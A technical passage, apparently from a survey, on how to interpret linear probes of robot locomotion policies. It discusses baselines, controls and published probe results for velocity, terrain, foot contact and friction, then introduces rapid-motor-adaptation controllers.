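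A low reverse score can have an innocent cause. Suppose one unit of a 256-unit layer equals the target and the other 255 are unrelated to it and to one another, all with the same variance. Forward $R^2$ is 1 and reverse $R^2$ is 1/256, about 0.004, although no single variable could do better in such a layer. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compare the score with a ceiling. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances of the layer's principal components, and the targets vary in $r$ independent directions, then

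$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

In the 256-unit example the ceiling is also 1/256, so the target's share is as large as it can be. In the squeezed network the ceiling is 0.9999, but velocity's share is close to zero.

Spectral concentration measures whether the variables lie along the layer's leading directions. The researcher takes the top $r$ principal components, rescales each to unit variance and computes the reverse $R^2$ of the result:

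$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} R^2_j,$$

where $R^2_j$ is the share of component $j$'s variance that is linear in the variables. Trained networks scored close to 1 at every width in the simulation. Untrained ones climbed from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024, so this measure separates the two less clearly in wide layers.

The last diagnostic is whether a probe generalizes beyond the data it was fitted on. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes on points near the center of the square and tested them on points farther out, using the ordinary forward $R^2$. At width 1,024, probes on untrained networks still scored 0.892, compared with 1.000 for networks trained with weight decay and 0.996 for networks trained without it. A comparable test in walking would fit a velocity probe at commanded speeds below 0.8 m/s and score it at higher speeds, or fit it on flat ground and score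 it on stairs.

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied these diagnostics to pretrained vision models. For the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, DINOv3-B/16 gave a forward $R^2$ of 0.88, against 0.33 for an untrained copy. Part of that gap was an artifact of using the same ridge penalty for both networks, which regularized the untrained copy's probe more strongly because the untrained activations had much less variance. With a penalty chosen for each network by cross-validation, forward $R^2$ was 0.91 for the trained model and 0.66 for the untrained copy. Reverse $R^2$ still differed about eightfold, at 0.188 and 0.023.

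A high reverse score can also come from the input rather than from training. On simple renderings of a single colored object, the untrained copy of the model had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.67, while the pretrained model had only 0.11. The raw pixels scored 0.84, because object size and color account for most of what changes between those images. A walking policy's observation consists largely of joint angles, joint speeds and previous actions, which all vary with each stride, so an untrained policy could well score high on any variable that follows the stride.

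The tests covered simulations and vision models, not controllers. Low scores on the diagnostics show only that the chosen variables do not linearly account for most of the layer's variance. A policy might still depend on friction but encode it along a curve, or in a direction with little variance, as the squeezed network encodes velocity.

### Quantities that the policy receives as inputs

A probe can probably decode a quantity in the observation from almost anywhere in the network. For example, in the humanoid policy of Pan and colleagues, a probe on the layer just before the action output recovers the 50-number observation with an $R^2$ of 0.97.

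That observation includes the velocity command. A robot that follows its commands well moves at nearly the commanded speed, so a probe can score well on velocity by recovering the command. Suppose the commands are spread evenly between −1 and 1 m/s, and the actual speed differs from the command by an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The variance is 0.333 for the command and 0.04 for the error, so the command alone predicts speed with an $R^2$ of $0.333/0.373 = 0.89$.

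The baseline for this problem is the same ridge regression fitted to the raw observation history. For a feedforward policy, that history should contain exactly the readings the network receives. A recurrent policy has no fixed window, so the researcher has to lengthen the history until the score stops rising. One second of the humanoid's observations contains 2,500 numbers, compared with 256 in a hidden layer, so the baseline needs its own ridge penalty. If the baseline scores as well as the probe on the activations, the quantity is no easier to read out linearly from the network than from the observation history.

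Subtracting the two scores can mislead, however, because a layer may discard some inputs while adding something from memory. Suppose three unrelated parts of the velocity signal account for 60%, 20% and 20% of its variance. A linear probe can recover the 60% part and one of the 20% parts from the raw history. The layer keeps the 60% part, drops that 20% part and supplies the other. Both probes score 0.80, so the difference is zero, but a probe given both the history and the activations scores 1.00. *Conditional probing* (2021), on text representations, describes a comparison that detects this gain. Both probes receive the baseline inputs, but one also receives the activations while the other receives zeros in their place, so any improvement must come from something the activations add. In the example, the improvement is 0.20.

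A linear probe on raw readings cannot multiply them together, so a network could beat this baseline merely because its units compute products, even with random weights. An untrained network of the same shape tests for that. The researcher should feed it the observations recorded while the trained policy walked, because an untrained policy would fall over and produce different data. The comparison should use several untrained copies, each initialized the same way as the trained policy and given a separately tuned probe penalty. If the policy is recurrent, the untrained copies also carry traces of past readings in their state, so they show how much memory the network has without training.

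A probe can be almost as accurate on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used linear probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of language networks. The probe was 96.6% accurate on the second layer of ELMo, a trained recurrent network, and 96.3% accurate on an untrained recurrent network given ELMo's word embeddings.

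### Gait phase and command

Walking is periodic, so a network that tracks only where it is in the stride can predict many quantities. The trunk's vertical speed, for example, rises and falls in much the same way at every step. Suppose gait phase and command together explain 90% of a target's variance, and a probe on the activations scores 0.93. If the probe reproduces the part that phase and command predict, which is likely when the policy receives both as inputs, it explains only

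$$\frac{0.93 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0.30$$

of the remainder. The remaining 10% is where the robot slips, gets pushed or meets an unexpected step. An estimate of the robot's actual state would be most useful there, and the probe misses 70% of it.

To measure this, the researcher regresses out phase and command. The regression should include several sine and cosine terms, $\sin 2\pi n\varphi$ and $\cos 2\pi n\varphi$ for $n = 1, 2, 3$, because the target can follow any repeating curve. It should also include the command and its products with those terms, because a faster gait usually has larger swings. With a three-part command, that makes 27 terms. The researcher fits this regression on the training episodes, subtracts its predictions from both the target and the activations, and fits the probe to what is left. The score is the share of the target's remainder that the activations explain on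 held-out episodes.

A probe for foot contact can score well using only the gait clock. The training reward of Pan and colleagues penalizes force on a foot during the swing part of the clock and movement of the foot during the stance part. A policy that satisfies this reward puts its feet down on schedule, and the clock is one of its inputs. If a foot's contact matches the clock at 95% of time steps, a classifier that uses only the clock is 95% accurate. Performance on early and late touchdowns is therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

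The phase in this correction should come from the clock. A foot in its stance phase is by definition on the ground, so phase computed from the contact log already encodes foot contact, and regressing it out would remove the whole target.

With this correction, even a policy with a perfect internal estimate of velocity would lose most of its credit, because that estimate mostly agrees with the command. The correction leaves a narrower test of whether the activations follow departures from the expected motion, so the data must contain enough departures. Random disturbances provide them. Pan and colleagues disturb the robot's linear velocity by up to 1 m/s every 1 to 5 s during training, and a researcher can do the same while recording data for a probe.

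### The number of independent friction values

A high probe score for friction can be misleading because each episode usually supplies only one friction value. Suppose a researcher records 200 episodes of 1,000 steps each and averages the activations of a 256-unit layer over each episode. The probe then has 256 weights and an intercept to fit only 200 friction values. It can generally match all of them exactly, even if they are random numbers.

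A probe fitted to individual rows is more constrained, because the activations change during an episode while the target does not. It can still distinguish episodes by the robot's mass or motors, so the split has to be by environment.

Such a split also shows how little data there is, because dividing the 200 episodes 80/20 leaves only 40 friction values for testing. If the predictions, averaged over each episode, correlate with friction at $r = 0.71$, the squared correlation is 0.50, with a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.70 under the usual normal approximation. A second policy that scored 0.35 or 0.65 would not be clearly different from the first.

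Running more robots adds friction values, while running longer episodes does not. A simulator that runs 4,096 robots in parallel can supply 4,096 values in one 20-second run, and the researcher can save space by keeping only a few time steps from each robot. Even then, if friction were unrelated to the activations, an unpenalized probe with 256 weights, fitted to one averaged activation vector per robot, would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.06 on its training data and score slightly below 0 on new robots.

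Velocity lies between these extremes. If each velocity reading correlates with the next at 0.98, and the correlation decays geometrically over time, 200,000 rows contain roughly as much information about the average velocity as 2,000 independent rows. Rows 20 ms apart are nearly identical, so velocity probes also need splits by environment.

### Control tasks and shuffled targets

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorize. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

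On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but much better at memorizing random ones, which is a good argument for keeping probes linear.

A friction value that stays fixed for an episode has the same structure as a random tag that stays fixed for a word. A researcher can shuffle the friction values among episodes, refit the probe and compare the scores. With random row splits, the probe may also score high on the shuffled values, which would show that it is recognizing episodes. With splits by environment, nothing the probe memorized from the training episodes applies to the test episodes, so its score on the shuffled values should be near or below 0.

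A good control for a velocity probe is to exchange whole velocity traces between episodes with the same commands and gait timing. If the probe still predicts the exchanged traces well, its score comes from the commands and gait timing. Shuffling the velocity log row by row is a weaker control because it destroys the rhythm that makes velocity easy to predict.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, so the control is not much like the real problem. This limits what selectivity can show, because a probe with a low control score isn't memorizing but may still be reading the policy's inputs.

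One shuffle is also too few to judge the friction score against. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of language models, compares a control with random labels to one with random probe directions. The two controls differed more in the spread of their scores than in their averages, so the paper scales each result by its control's spread. For friction, this means repeating the shuffle many times and checking how far the real score lies outside the range of shuffled scores.

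In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) used shuffled targets on networks much closer to walking policies. They studied three world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, on simple simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart. They recorded 1,000 episodes for each task, split them 80/20 without dividing any episode, and trained small nonlinear probes to predict positions and velocities. They then trained a control probe on shuffled targets and reported each original probe's error as a percentage of the control's error on the true targets.

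Errors were mostly 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. When two of the models received one image of the cart instead of three successive ones, the velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than the control. This is expected, because a single image shows no motion. The control probe takes the true state as its input rather than a network's activations, so its error is the same for every model. It therefore provides a common baseline for uninformed guessing, but it does not measure how well an untrained encoder would do.

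Each of these baselines tests one explanation and leaves others standing:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on the raw observation history | The inputs already give the target linearly | Random units supply the missing products |
| Untrained network of the same shape | Any layer this wide would do | Training only made phase and command easier to read |
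| Phase and command regressed out | The target follows the stride and the command | Random units respond to slips and pushes too |
| Splits by environment | The probe recognizes episodes | The probe reads inputs that work in any episode |
| Shuffled targets | The probe can fit arbitrary values | The signal is real but comes from the inputs |

### Equal scores from two policies

Suppose two policies, trained from different seeds, each give a velocity probe an $R^2$ of 0.93 on the same recordings. If phase and command alone explain 90% of the variance, the policies may have nothing in common except the clock and command inputs that the engineer gave them both. Each probe also explains 30% of the remaining variance, but one might do so during pushes and the other during slips.

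Two probes with equal scores can still make quite different predictions. For least-squares probes, the mean squared difference between their predictions can be as large as $4R^2(1-R^2)$ times the target's variance. At $R^2 = 0.93$, this limit is 0.26 times the variance, which corresponds to a typical difference of about half the target's standard deviation. Since both probes run on the same recordings, the researcher can compare their errors moment by moment. Matching errors are ambiguous, because two networks will make the same mistakes wherever the sensor history lacks the information. A strong probe on the raw sensor history helps identify those moments.

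Controllers with equal probe scores can also perform very differently. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a set of planners for the cart and pole that all used the true state as their representation, so each had a probe score of 1. They then added increasing amounts of noise to the dynamics the planners used for prediction. As the noise increased, reward fell but the probe score stayed at 1.

Two equal values of $R^2$ therefore show that the quantity can be decoded from both networks, and that each probe misses the same share of its variance on the data tested. If both scores also exceed the baselines, they are not explained by the policies' inputs, the regularity of the gait or the width of the layers, and training has probably made the quantity easier to decode from each network. The scores do not show whether the networks encode the quantity in the same way. Testing that requires a direct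 comparison, such as applying one network's probe to the other.

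## Probing experiments on velocity, terrain, contact and friction

Pan and colleagues come close to such a comparison for walking robots, but they never apply one network's probe to another. They trained two blind policies from separate initial weights, one for a humanoid and one for the Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, and fitted the same kind of ridge probe to both. The policies have the same design and training method but different inputs and outputs. The humanoid's observation contains 50 numbers and covers 13 joints. The Go1 has 12 joints, so the same list of sensors produces 47 numbers.

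### The same probes on a humanoid and a quadruped

The LSTM feeds a 256-unit layer called the shared trunk, followed by the policy head, which has two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and produces the joint targets. The training-only reconstruction branch also starts from the trunk and predicts velocity, terrain and the noise-free observation one control step (20 ms) ahead. Its error updates the LSTM and the trunk, but the policy head learns only from reward.

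Training ran for 6,000 iterations of 98,304 steps, or about 590 million decisions. Two thirds of the terrain was stairs, with steps up to 25 cm high, and the rest was slopes and rough ground. Pan and colleagues then probed the trunk and both layers of the head, and scored the probes on separate environments. For a target with several components, they averaged the components' $R^2$ values, weighted by variance.

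In the humanoid's second hidden layer, the last before the action, the probes scored 0.76 for body velocity, 0.54 for the height scan and 0.66 for forward grade (the slope of the ground ahead). Pan and colleagues also fitted probes to the network's own reconstructions of these quantities from the training branch, and these probes scored 0.88, 0.92 and 0.93.

The higher scores measure how well probes predict the decoder's reconstruction of the terrain rather than the true terrain. The decoder computes the reconstruction from the trunk's activations alone, so the trunk contains everything needed to reproduce it, whereas the true terrain includes stairs that the robot hasn't touched yet. High scores for reconstructions are therefore unsurprising at the trunk, and Pan and colleagues give more weight to the scores staying high two layers later.

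The two sets of scores together give a rough idea of where information goes missing. Training on squared error pushes a reconstruction toward the average of all true values that fit the trunk's activations. If it reaches that average, the leftover error is uncorrelated with anything the policy head computes from the trunk, and

$$R^2_{\text{true}} = s\,R^2_{\text{rec}},$$

where $s$ is the share of the true variance that the reconstruction captures. Ignoring the 20 ms offset between the two targets, $s$ is $0.54/0.92 \approx 0.59$ for the height scan and $0.76/0.88 \approx 0.86$ for velocity. On this estimate, 41% of the variance in terrain height is missing at the trunk already, and a linear readout of the second hidden layer misses only about 5% more. For velocity the two losses are about 14% and 10%. Most of the shortfall on terrain thus seems to come from what a blind robot can infer,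 and little of it from the policy head.

A quantity can also score poorly even when the policy receives it as an input. The humanoid's policy receives its turning rate and joint speeds at every step, but the probes recovered them with an $R^2$ of only 0.46 and 0.50, well below the score for body velocity, which is not an input. The complete observation still scored 0.97 because its score is an average weighted by variance, and much of that variance comes from the previous action, which also scored 0.97. Since $R^2$ cannot exceed 1, joint speeds, at 0.50, can account for at most 6% of the total variance. The velocity score is also a variance-weighted average, taken over three components, and forward speed probably dominates it.

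Pan and colleagues report no scores for an untrained network or for a probe on the raw observation history. The velocity command is an input and may account for some of the 0.76, though how much is hard to guess. Over the last 100 training iterations, the humanoid's forward speed differed from the commanded speed by 0.57 on average, presumably in m/s, which suggests the command was a poor guide to actual speed on this terrain.

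### What differs between the two bodies

The Go1's scores follow broadly the same pattern. Reconstructed quantities remain decodable in the second hidden layer, and forward grade is again the best preserved single descriptor of the terrain. But a probe recovers projected gravity, the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, better on the Go1 ($R^2$ of 0.85) than on the humanoid (0.69). It recovers the reconstructed height scan better on the humanoid (0.92) than on the Go1 (0.72). Pan and colleagues suggest that the Go1's policy organizes terrain information more around the tilt of the body, while the humanoid's represents the local ground more explicitly.

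The difference in gravity scores may have a simpler explanation. A quadruped's body tends to tilt with the stairs because its front and hind feet are at different heights, while a humanoid can stay upright. More tilt means more variance in the target, which gives a higher $R^2$ for the same error. The unexplained share of variance is 0.31 for the humanoid and 0.15 for the Go1, so equal errors would produce these scores if projected gravity had about twice the variance on the Go1. Measuring the errors in degrees of tilt would test this explanation.

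It doesn't explain the difference in the height scan. That difference could reflect a real difference in organization, but it could also come from the two separate nonlinear decoders that produce the reconstructions. A linear probe would do worse on the decoder whose output depends more nonlinearly on the trunk, even if both trunks held the same amount of information about the ground.

A bigger difficulty is that the experiment probed one policy per body. Two Go1 policies trained with different seeds might differ by 0.1 or 0.2 on some of these scores. If so, the contrast with the humanoid would be weak evidence that the difference in legs matters. Training policies with several seeds for each robot would settle this. For now, the experiment supports the weakest of the four claims about shared variables, that a linear probe can recover velocity and coarse terrain from both networks.

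### Terrain after the first stair contact

Terrain is the clearest case of something a blind policy has to infer. Pan and colleagues tracked the humanoid's terrain reconstruction through its first collision with a staircase, in which the left foot hits the vertical face of the first step with a horizontal force of 0.79 kN. The policy has no force sensor, so it can detect the collision only through its effect on the joints and body.

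At that moment the reconstructed slope rises to 0.175 radians. The true slope is about 0.3, roughly that of a staircase with 10 cm steps and 30 cm treads. The reconstructed height map is still nearly flat, and its error peaks. From 0.3 s after the collision, the right foot makes several lighter contacts and the reconstructed slope keeps rising, passing 0.5 radians at 0.42 s. At 0.52 s the height map shows a coherent ascent. The reconstructed slope moves back toward the true value, and the height error falls, only after the left foot finds support on the first tread, one second (50 decisions) after the collision.

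This sequence is better evidence of inference than an average $R^2$. The collision does not affect the gait clock, so the clock cannot explain the jump in the reconstructed slope. The later values are more ambiguous, because a robot halfway up a step has bent legs and perhaps a tilted body, and both appear in its current observation. Testing a decoder on only the current observation over the same second would show how much the network's memory adds. The sequence also covers only one event on one robot.

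The reconstructions smooth out sharp edges, so the drop at the lip of a stair appears as a nearly flat surface. One would expect this from training on squared error when the sensor history fits several edge positions. On the Go1, a probe for the signed step edge, which describes that discontinuity, scored below 0. The policies therefore seem to encode something like the local slope, which is less than the term "terrain height" implies.

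In another test, Pan and colleagues cut the humanoid's policy off from its sensors for one simulated second by feeding each reconstructed observation back in as the next input, 50 times in a row. When they did this during a steady climb, the predicted robot kept moving forward with alternating legs. When they started just after the first stair contact, it ended in a strongly unbalanced pose. This suggests that the network's estimates are least coherent just after an unexpected event, which an average over a long recording would hide. It doesn't mean that the real robot would fall, because errors build up in such a loop.

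### Variables that training put there

The reconstruction loss trained the trunk to encode velocity and terrain, so finding them there mostly confirms that the training worked. Finding that they persist through the policy head is more informative, since that part had no reconstruction loss, but a head with random weights would also preserve much of what the trunk contains. A researcher could test this by resetting the head's weights, leaving the trunk unchanged and refitting the probes.

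Pan and colleagues also trained a recurrent policy of the same design without either reconstruction target, so it learned from reward alone. Probing this policy could show whether these variables emerge without a reconstruction loss. They report its training curves, but no probe scores for it or for the three reward-only policies they trained for comparison.

One of those three is a feedforward policy that receives one observation at a time, so it has no memory beyond its previous action. Its average terrain level, which measures the difficulty of the training terrain, peaked at 4.15, compared with 5.54 for the full method and 5.89 for a recurrent policy that received a height map. A blind robot can evidently progress quite far through the curriculum with almost no memory, so we can't assume that a reward-only policy had to build up an estimate of the terrain.

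A similar doubt applies to the student policy in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. If a decoder recovers terrain from the student, that may be because the student learned from a teacher that had the true terrain as an input.

Mitchell, Merkt and colleagues (2022), in *VAE-Loco*, compared versions of one network with and without supervision on foot contact. The network is a variational autoencoder that compresses 0.4 s of a quadruped's recent states into a latent vector, then uses that vector to predict the current state and the next few. A separate controller converts these predictions into motor torques. The network learned from simulated trotting produced by a conventional planner rather than from reward, and its input includes the contact forces.

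Mitchell and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the latent vector which feet are on the ground. In the main version, the classifier's gradient also updated the encoder. In a second version, they blocked that gradient, so only the prediction of motion shaped the latent space. They then plotted latent vectors in two dimensions and colored each by the stance the classifier assigned. Stances formed regions in both plots, but the boundaries were crisp and lined up with one latent dimension in the main version, and were fuzzy and rotated by about 30 degrees in the second.

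Some contact structure therefore emerges when a network is trained only to predict a trot, at least if it receives contact forces. The rotation would not affect a linear probe, which can use any direction. The fuzziness might lower the probe's accuracy, but the plots don't show by how much. They show only two of the 125 latent dimensions, so a boundary that also depends on a third dimension would look blurred. The colors come from the classifier, so they show how it divides the space, not how accurate it is. Fitting a linear probe for true contact to both versions would have allowed a numerical comparison.

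### Body velocity

The separate estimator of Ji and colleagues, which used only 60 ms of joint history, gives an idea of how much information about velocity the sensors contain. In simulation, on flat ground with commands from −1.75 to 3.5 m/s, its typical error in forward velocity was 0.024 m/s. If the actual speeds were spread evenly over that range, this error would correspond to an $R^2$ above 0.999. On the real robot, in tests with sudden speed commands, the error was 0.11 m/s on normal ground and 0.12 m/s on a slippery plate.

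The humanoid's 0.76 is much lower, but the tests differ in almost every respect. The humanoid's training covered stairs and disturbances, and its score comes from a linear readout of a layer that serves to produce actions. Ji and colleagues' steady-state test excludes the hard moments, when a foot slips or the robot changes speed.

How the robot moves also affects the score. Ji and colleagues trained another policy on the true state and fitted an estimator to it afterwards. That estimator's forward velocity error was 0.060 m/s, more than twice that of the estimator trained together with its policy. They hypothesize that joint training teaches the policy to avoid states where the estimates are unreliable. Two policies could therefore get different velocity scores because one moves in a way that makes velocity easier to infer.

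Ji and colleagues also trained a policy with no estimator. It earned 94% of the full method's reward and followed forward commands with a typical error of 0.17 m/s, compared with 0.11 m/s for the full method. The policy may have inferred its speed internally, or it may have learned that a certain way of stepping produces a certain speed on flat ground, which requires no estimate. A probe could help distinguish these explanations, especially on data that includes pushes, but the published comparison covers only reward and tracking.

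Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, asked which inputs a policy relies on when velocity is among them. They trained simulated policies for the Unitree A1 quadruped with nine kinds of sensory input, 64 numbers in all, and applied integrated gradients, a method that credits each input with a share of the network's output. With zero as the reference input, the credit of input $x_i$ is

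$$G_i = \sum_j \left\lvert\, x_i \cdot \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{\partial F_j\!\left(\tfrac{k}{p}\,x\right)}{\partial x_i} \right\rvert,$$

where $F_j$ is the $j$-th action and $p = 25$ is the number of points on the line from zero to the actual input. Averaging the gradient along this line gives credit to an input even if the action has stopped responding to it at its current value. Yu and colleagues discarded credits below the overall average, summed the rest over the whole motion and averaged them over the components of each input.

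Joint positions, the gravity direction, and the body's linear and angular velocity ranked highest among the inputs, with about 80% of the total credit. The ranking varied only slightly among several policies trained for each skill, and it held on rough ground and at different gait frequencies. This is one of the few findings here that extends across separately trained networks, but it concerns the inputs, not how the networks encode them.

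Yu and colleagues then trained trotting policies with fewer inputs. A policy that received only joint positions, gravity direction, linear velocity and a gait clock performed 99.1% as well as the policy with all the inputs. One that received only the five less important inputs reached 11.7% of the forward speed. This drop can't be attributed to the lack of velocity alone, because the second policy also lacked joint positions and gravity direction. The blind policies of Pan and colleagues walk without any velocity input, so measuring velocity directly is helpful but not necessary.

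### Foot contact

Contact should be easy to infer because a landing foot stops abruptly, which changes the motion of the leg's joints. On the real robot, the contact estimate of Ji and colleagues lagged the true contact by 0.04 s. They attribute the delay to flexible parts of the leg and to the 20 ms spacing of the joint history. If a policy's activations had a similar lag, a probe that compared them with simultaneous contact labels would show errors at every touchdown and liftoff. Shifting the labels by a few time steps would show whether the activations lack contact information or encode it late.

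Policies seem to work without an accurate contact signal. When Ji and colleagues removed the contact estimate from the policy's inputs, the final reward fell from 4.721 to 4.713, although training became slower and less stable. Yu and colleagues also found that foot contact ranked low, whether they supplied it as a smooth on-off signal or as a force.

The gait clock is a likely reason that contact ranked low. When Yu and colleagues included the clock in the analysis, it accounted for 28% of the measured importance for trotting and 38% for bounding, more than any sensory input. Its influence peaked twice per cycle, around the moments when feet land and lift off. Clock and contact were also correlated, and when two inputs carry similar information, a network can rely on either. The low rank of contact therefore doesn't show that contact is irrelevant to walking. Yu and colleagues note that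 load sensing might matter more with a clock that adjusts to the feet, and that they did not test soft or muddy ground.

Pan and colleagues, whose policies also receive a clock, did not use foot contact as a reconstruction target and do not discuss a probe score for it.

*VAE-Loco* provides better evidence that a learned representation of contact timing can control a robot. When Mitchell and colleagues overwrote a single latent dimension with an artificial oscillation, the robot stepped in time with it. The oscillation's period set the stepping rate, and its amplitude set how high the feet rose. They shortened each foot's swing to 125 ms, although every swing in the training data lasted 500 ms. Because they changed the latent vector directly, the result supports a causal role as well as decodability. The representation also depends on history, since the network could no longer learn where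 the robot was in its gait when it received 0.3 s of input instead of 0.4 s.

The same network also controlled a second robot, the 50 kg ANYmal C, although its training data came from the 35 kg ANYmal B. Mitchell and colleagues rescaled the torque readings and updated the separate controller's model of the body, but did not retrain the network. The network's representation worked on both bodies, but because there was only one network, this is no evidence that a network trained on ANYmal C would have learned the same representation.

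### Friction

In *Learning to See Physical Properties with Active Sensing Motor Policies*, Margolis, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that a better walking policy can make friction harder to estimate. They trained policies for the Go1 robot together with an estimator of friction and ground roughness, and compared a policy that received the estimates with one that did not. The policy that received them walked better, but its friction estimates were worse. Their explanation is that, with some sensor noise, two surfaces can be told apart only if the robot slips differently on them, and a policy that adapts well rarely slips on either.

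A small calculation shows how strongly the gait limits any readout. Suppose that friction $\mu$ is spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, and that the robot never pushes sideways with more than $\kappa$ times the force pressing its feet into the ground. A foot slips only if $\mu < \kappa$. Suppose also, generously, that a slip reveals $\mu$ exactly. If no foot slips, the sensor history shows only that $\mu$ lies between $\kappa$ and $b$, and the best guess is the midpoint. This happens with probability $(b-\kappa)/(b-a)$ and leaves a variance of $(b-\kappa)^2/12$, compared with $(b-a)^2/12$ at the start. For $\kappa$ between $a$ and $b$, the highest possible score is therefore

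$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \left(\frac{b-\kappa}{b-a}\right)^3.$$

Ji and colleagues trained with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0. Over that range, a probe can reach an $R^2$ of at most 0.42 for a gait with $\kappa = 0.5$, 0.23 for a gentler gait with $\kappa = 0.45$, and 0.96 for one that drags its feet hard enough to reach $\kappa = 0.8$. In the simulations of Pan and colleagues, the coefficient of static friction was never below 0.7. If a policy's gait kept $\kappa$ below 0.7, its feet would never slip and no probe could recover friction, whatever the network was capable of encoding.

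Margolis and colleagues deliberately changed the gait by rewarding accurate friction estimates, and the robot learned to slide one foot along the ground or swipe it vigorously. The loss on friction estimates fell to 0.47 of its value under the ordinary policy. The new policy used higher torques, though, and its roughness estimates got slightly worse, with a loss 1.06 times the ordinary policy's. When they rewarded accurate roughness estimates instead, the relative loss fell to 0.72 for roughness and was almost unchanged for friction, at 0.99. The appendix to *Learning to See Physical Properties with Active Sensing Motor Policies* adds that the policies kept a fixed trotting schedule, so the improvement came from how the feet moved within that rhythm.

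The ordinary gait reveals very slippery ground. Margolis and colleagues trained an image model on friction estimates from simulated walks over four surfaces. With data from the ordinary policy, the model could identify ice (friction coefficient 0.25) but could not distinguish gravel (1.17), brick (2.08) and grass (3.0). It distinguished all four with data from the foot-swiping policy. A robot commanded to walk at 1 m/s kept up its speed on all but the most slippery ground. Differences among the higher friction values hardly matter for an unloaded robot, so a policy trained on reward gains little reward by distinguishing them.

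A probe may therefore do better with a yes-or-no target, such as whether friction is below 0.4, than with the friction coefficient itself. A yes-or-no target is also closer to what a slip monitor needs.

Chen, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision*, trained a decoder to estimate friction separately under each foot from the last 50 observations and samples of the terrain's shape. They trained it independently of the policy, so its accuracy would measure what the observations contain rather than what the policy encodes. Their method of collecting data would still be useful for probes. Friction varied between patches of ground, from 0 to 1, so each robot could meet several values in one run, which provides more independent friction values than using one per episode.

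The dependence on gait matters most for comparisons between policies. Two seeds that process friction identically could get very different scores if one walks more gently and so slips less. Running both networks on the same recording removes this difference, as long as the recording contains slips. A humanoid and a quadruped cannot share a recording, so the researcher would have to choose commands and surfaces that make both slip about equally often.

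The scores for the four variables come in different units, and only those of Pan and colleagues apply one measure to two separately trained policies:

| Variable | Network | Trained to predict it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body velocity | Humanoid policy, Pan and colleagues | Yes | $R^2$ 0.76; own reconstruction 0.88 |
| Body velocity | Separate estimator, Ji and colleagues | Yes | Forward error 0.024 m/s in simulation |
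| Height scan | Humanoid policy, Pan and colleagues | Yes | $R^2$ 0.54; own reconstruction 0.92 |
| Height scan | Go1 policy, Pan and colleagues | Yes | Own reconstruction 0.72 |
| Forward grade | Humanoid policy, Pan and colleagues | Indirectly, through the height scan | $R^2$ 0.66; own reconstruction 0.93 |
| Projected gravity (an input) | Both policies, Pan and colleagues | Yes | $R^2$ 0.69 on the humanoid, 0.85 on the Go1 |
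| Foot contact | Separate estimator, Ji and colleagues | Yes | 0.04 s late on the real robot |
| Foot contact | Motion predictor, Mitchell and colleagues | In one of two versions | Crisp regions with supervision, fuzzy without; no score |
| Friction | Separate estimator, Margolis and colleagues | Yes | Relative loss 1.00 with ordinary walking, 0.47 with foot swiping |

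## The latent vectors of rapid-motor-adaptation controllers

A researcher looking for friction in an ordinary policy has to search whole layers of hidden units. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation, which narrows the search by compressing the simulator's description of the environment into eight numbers, called the extrinsics vector. The policy gets all its information about the ground and the load from this vector, the current observation and the last action.

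The design also makes controllers easier to compare. The network that produces the eight numbers takes the simulator's parameters as input, so a researcher can give two separately trained networks the same parameters without matching how the robots move.

### Three networks and two training phases

Kumar and colleagues used the A1, a 12 kg quadruped with 12 joints, and trained three networks:

$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t), \qquad \hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

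In this section $\mu$ is the encoder, not the friction coefficient. Its input $e_t$ has 17 numbers: three for mass and its position on the robot, twelve for motor strengths, one for friction and one for terrain height. To keep the height coarse, the simulator rounds the height under each foot to one decimal place and keeps the largest of the four. The encoder's output $z_t$ has eight numbers.

The policy $\pi$ also receives the 30-number state $x_t$, which consists of joint positions and speeds, the trunk's roll and pitch, and an on-off contact signal from each foot. Since foot contact is already an input and body velocity appears in neither $x_t$ nor $e_t$, only friction and terrain height remain, of the four quantities, to look for in $z$.

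In the first phase, Kumar and colleagues trained the encoder and the policy together by reinforcement learning for 1.2 billion simulated steps. The encoder had no training target of its own. Friction ranged from 0.05 to 4.5, the load from 0 to 6 kg, and motor strength from 0.9 to 1.1 times normal. The simulator redrew these values with probability 0.004 at each step, or about every 2.5 s. A full 10 s episode therefore contains about five friction values, which eases the usual shortage of independent values for friction probes.

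The encoder needs the simulator, so the real robot can't use it. In the second phase, Kumar and colleagues trained the adaptation module $\phi$ to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, half a second of walking, by minimizing

$$\lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2.$$

From the start of training, the policy walked using the module's own estimates, which were random at first, so the training data included stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the robot, the module updates $\hat z$ ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

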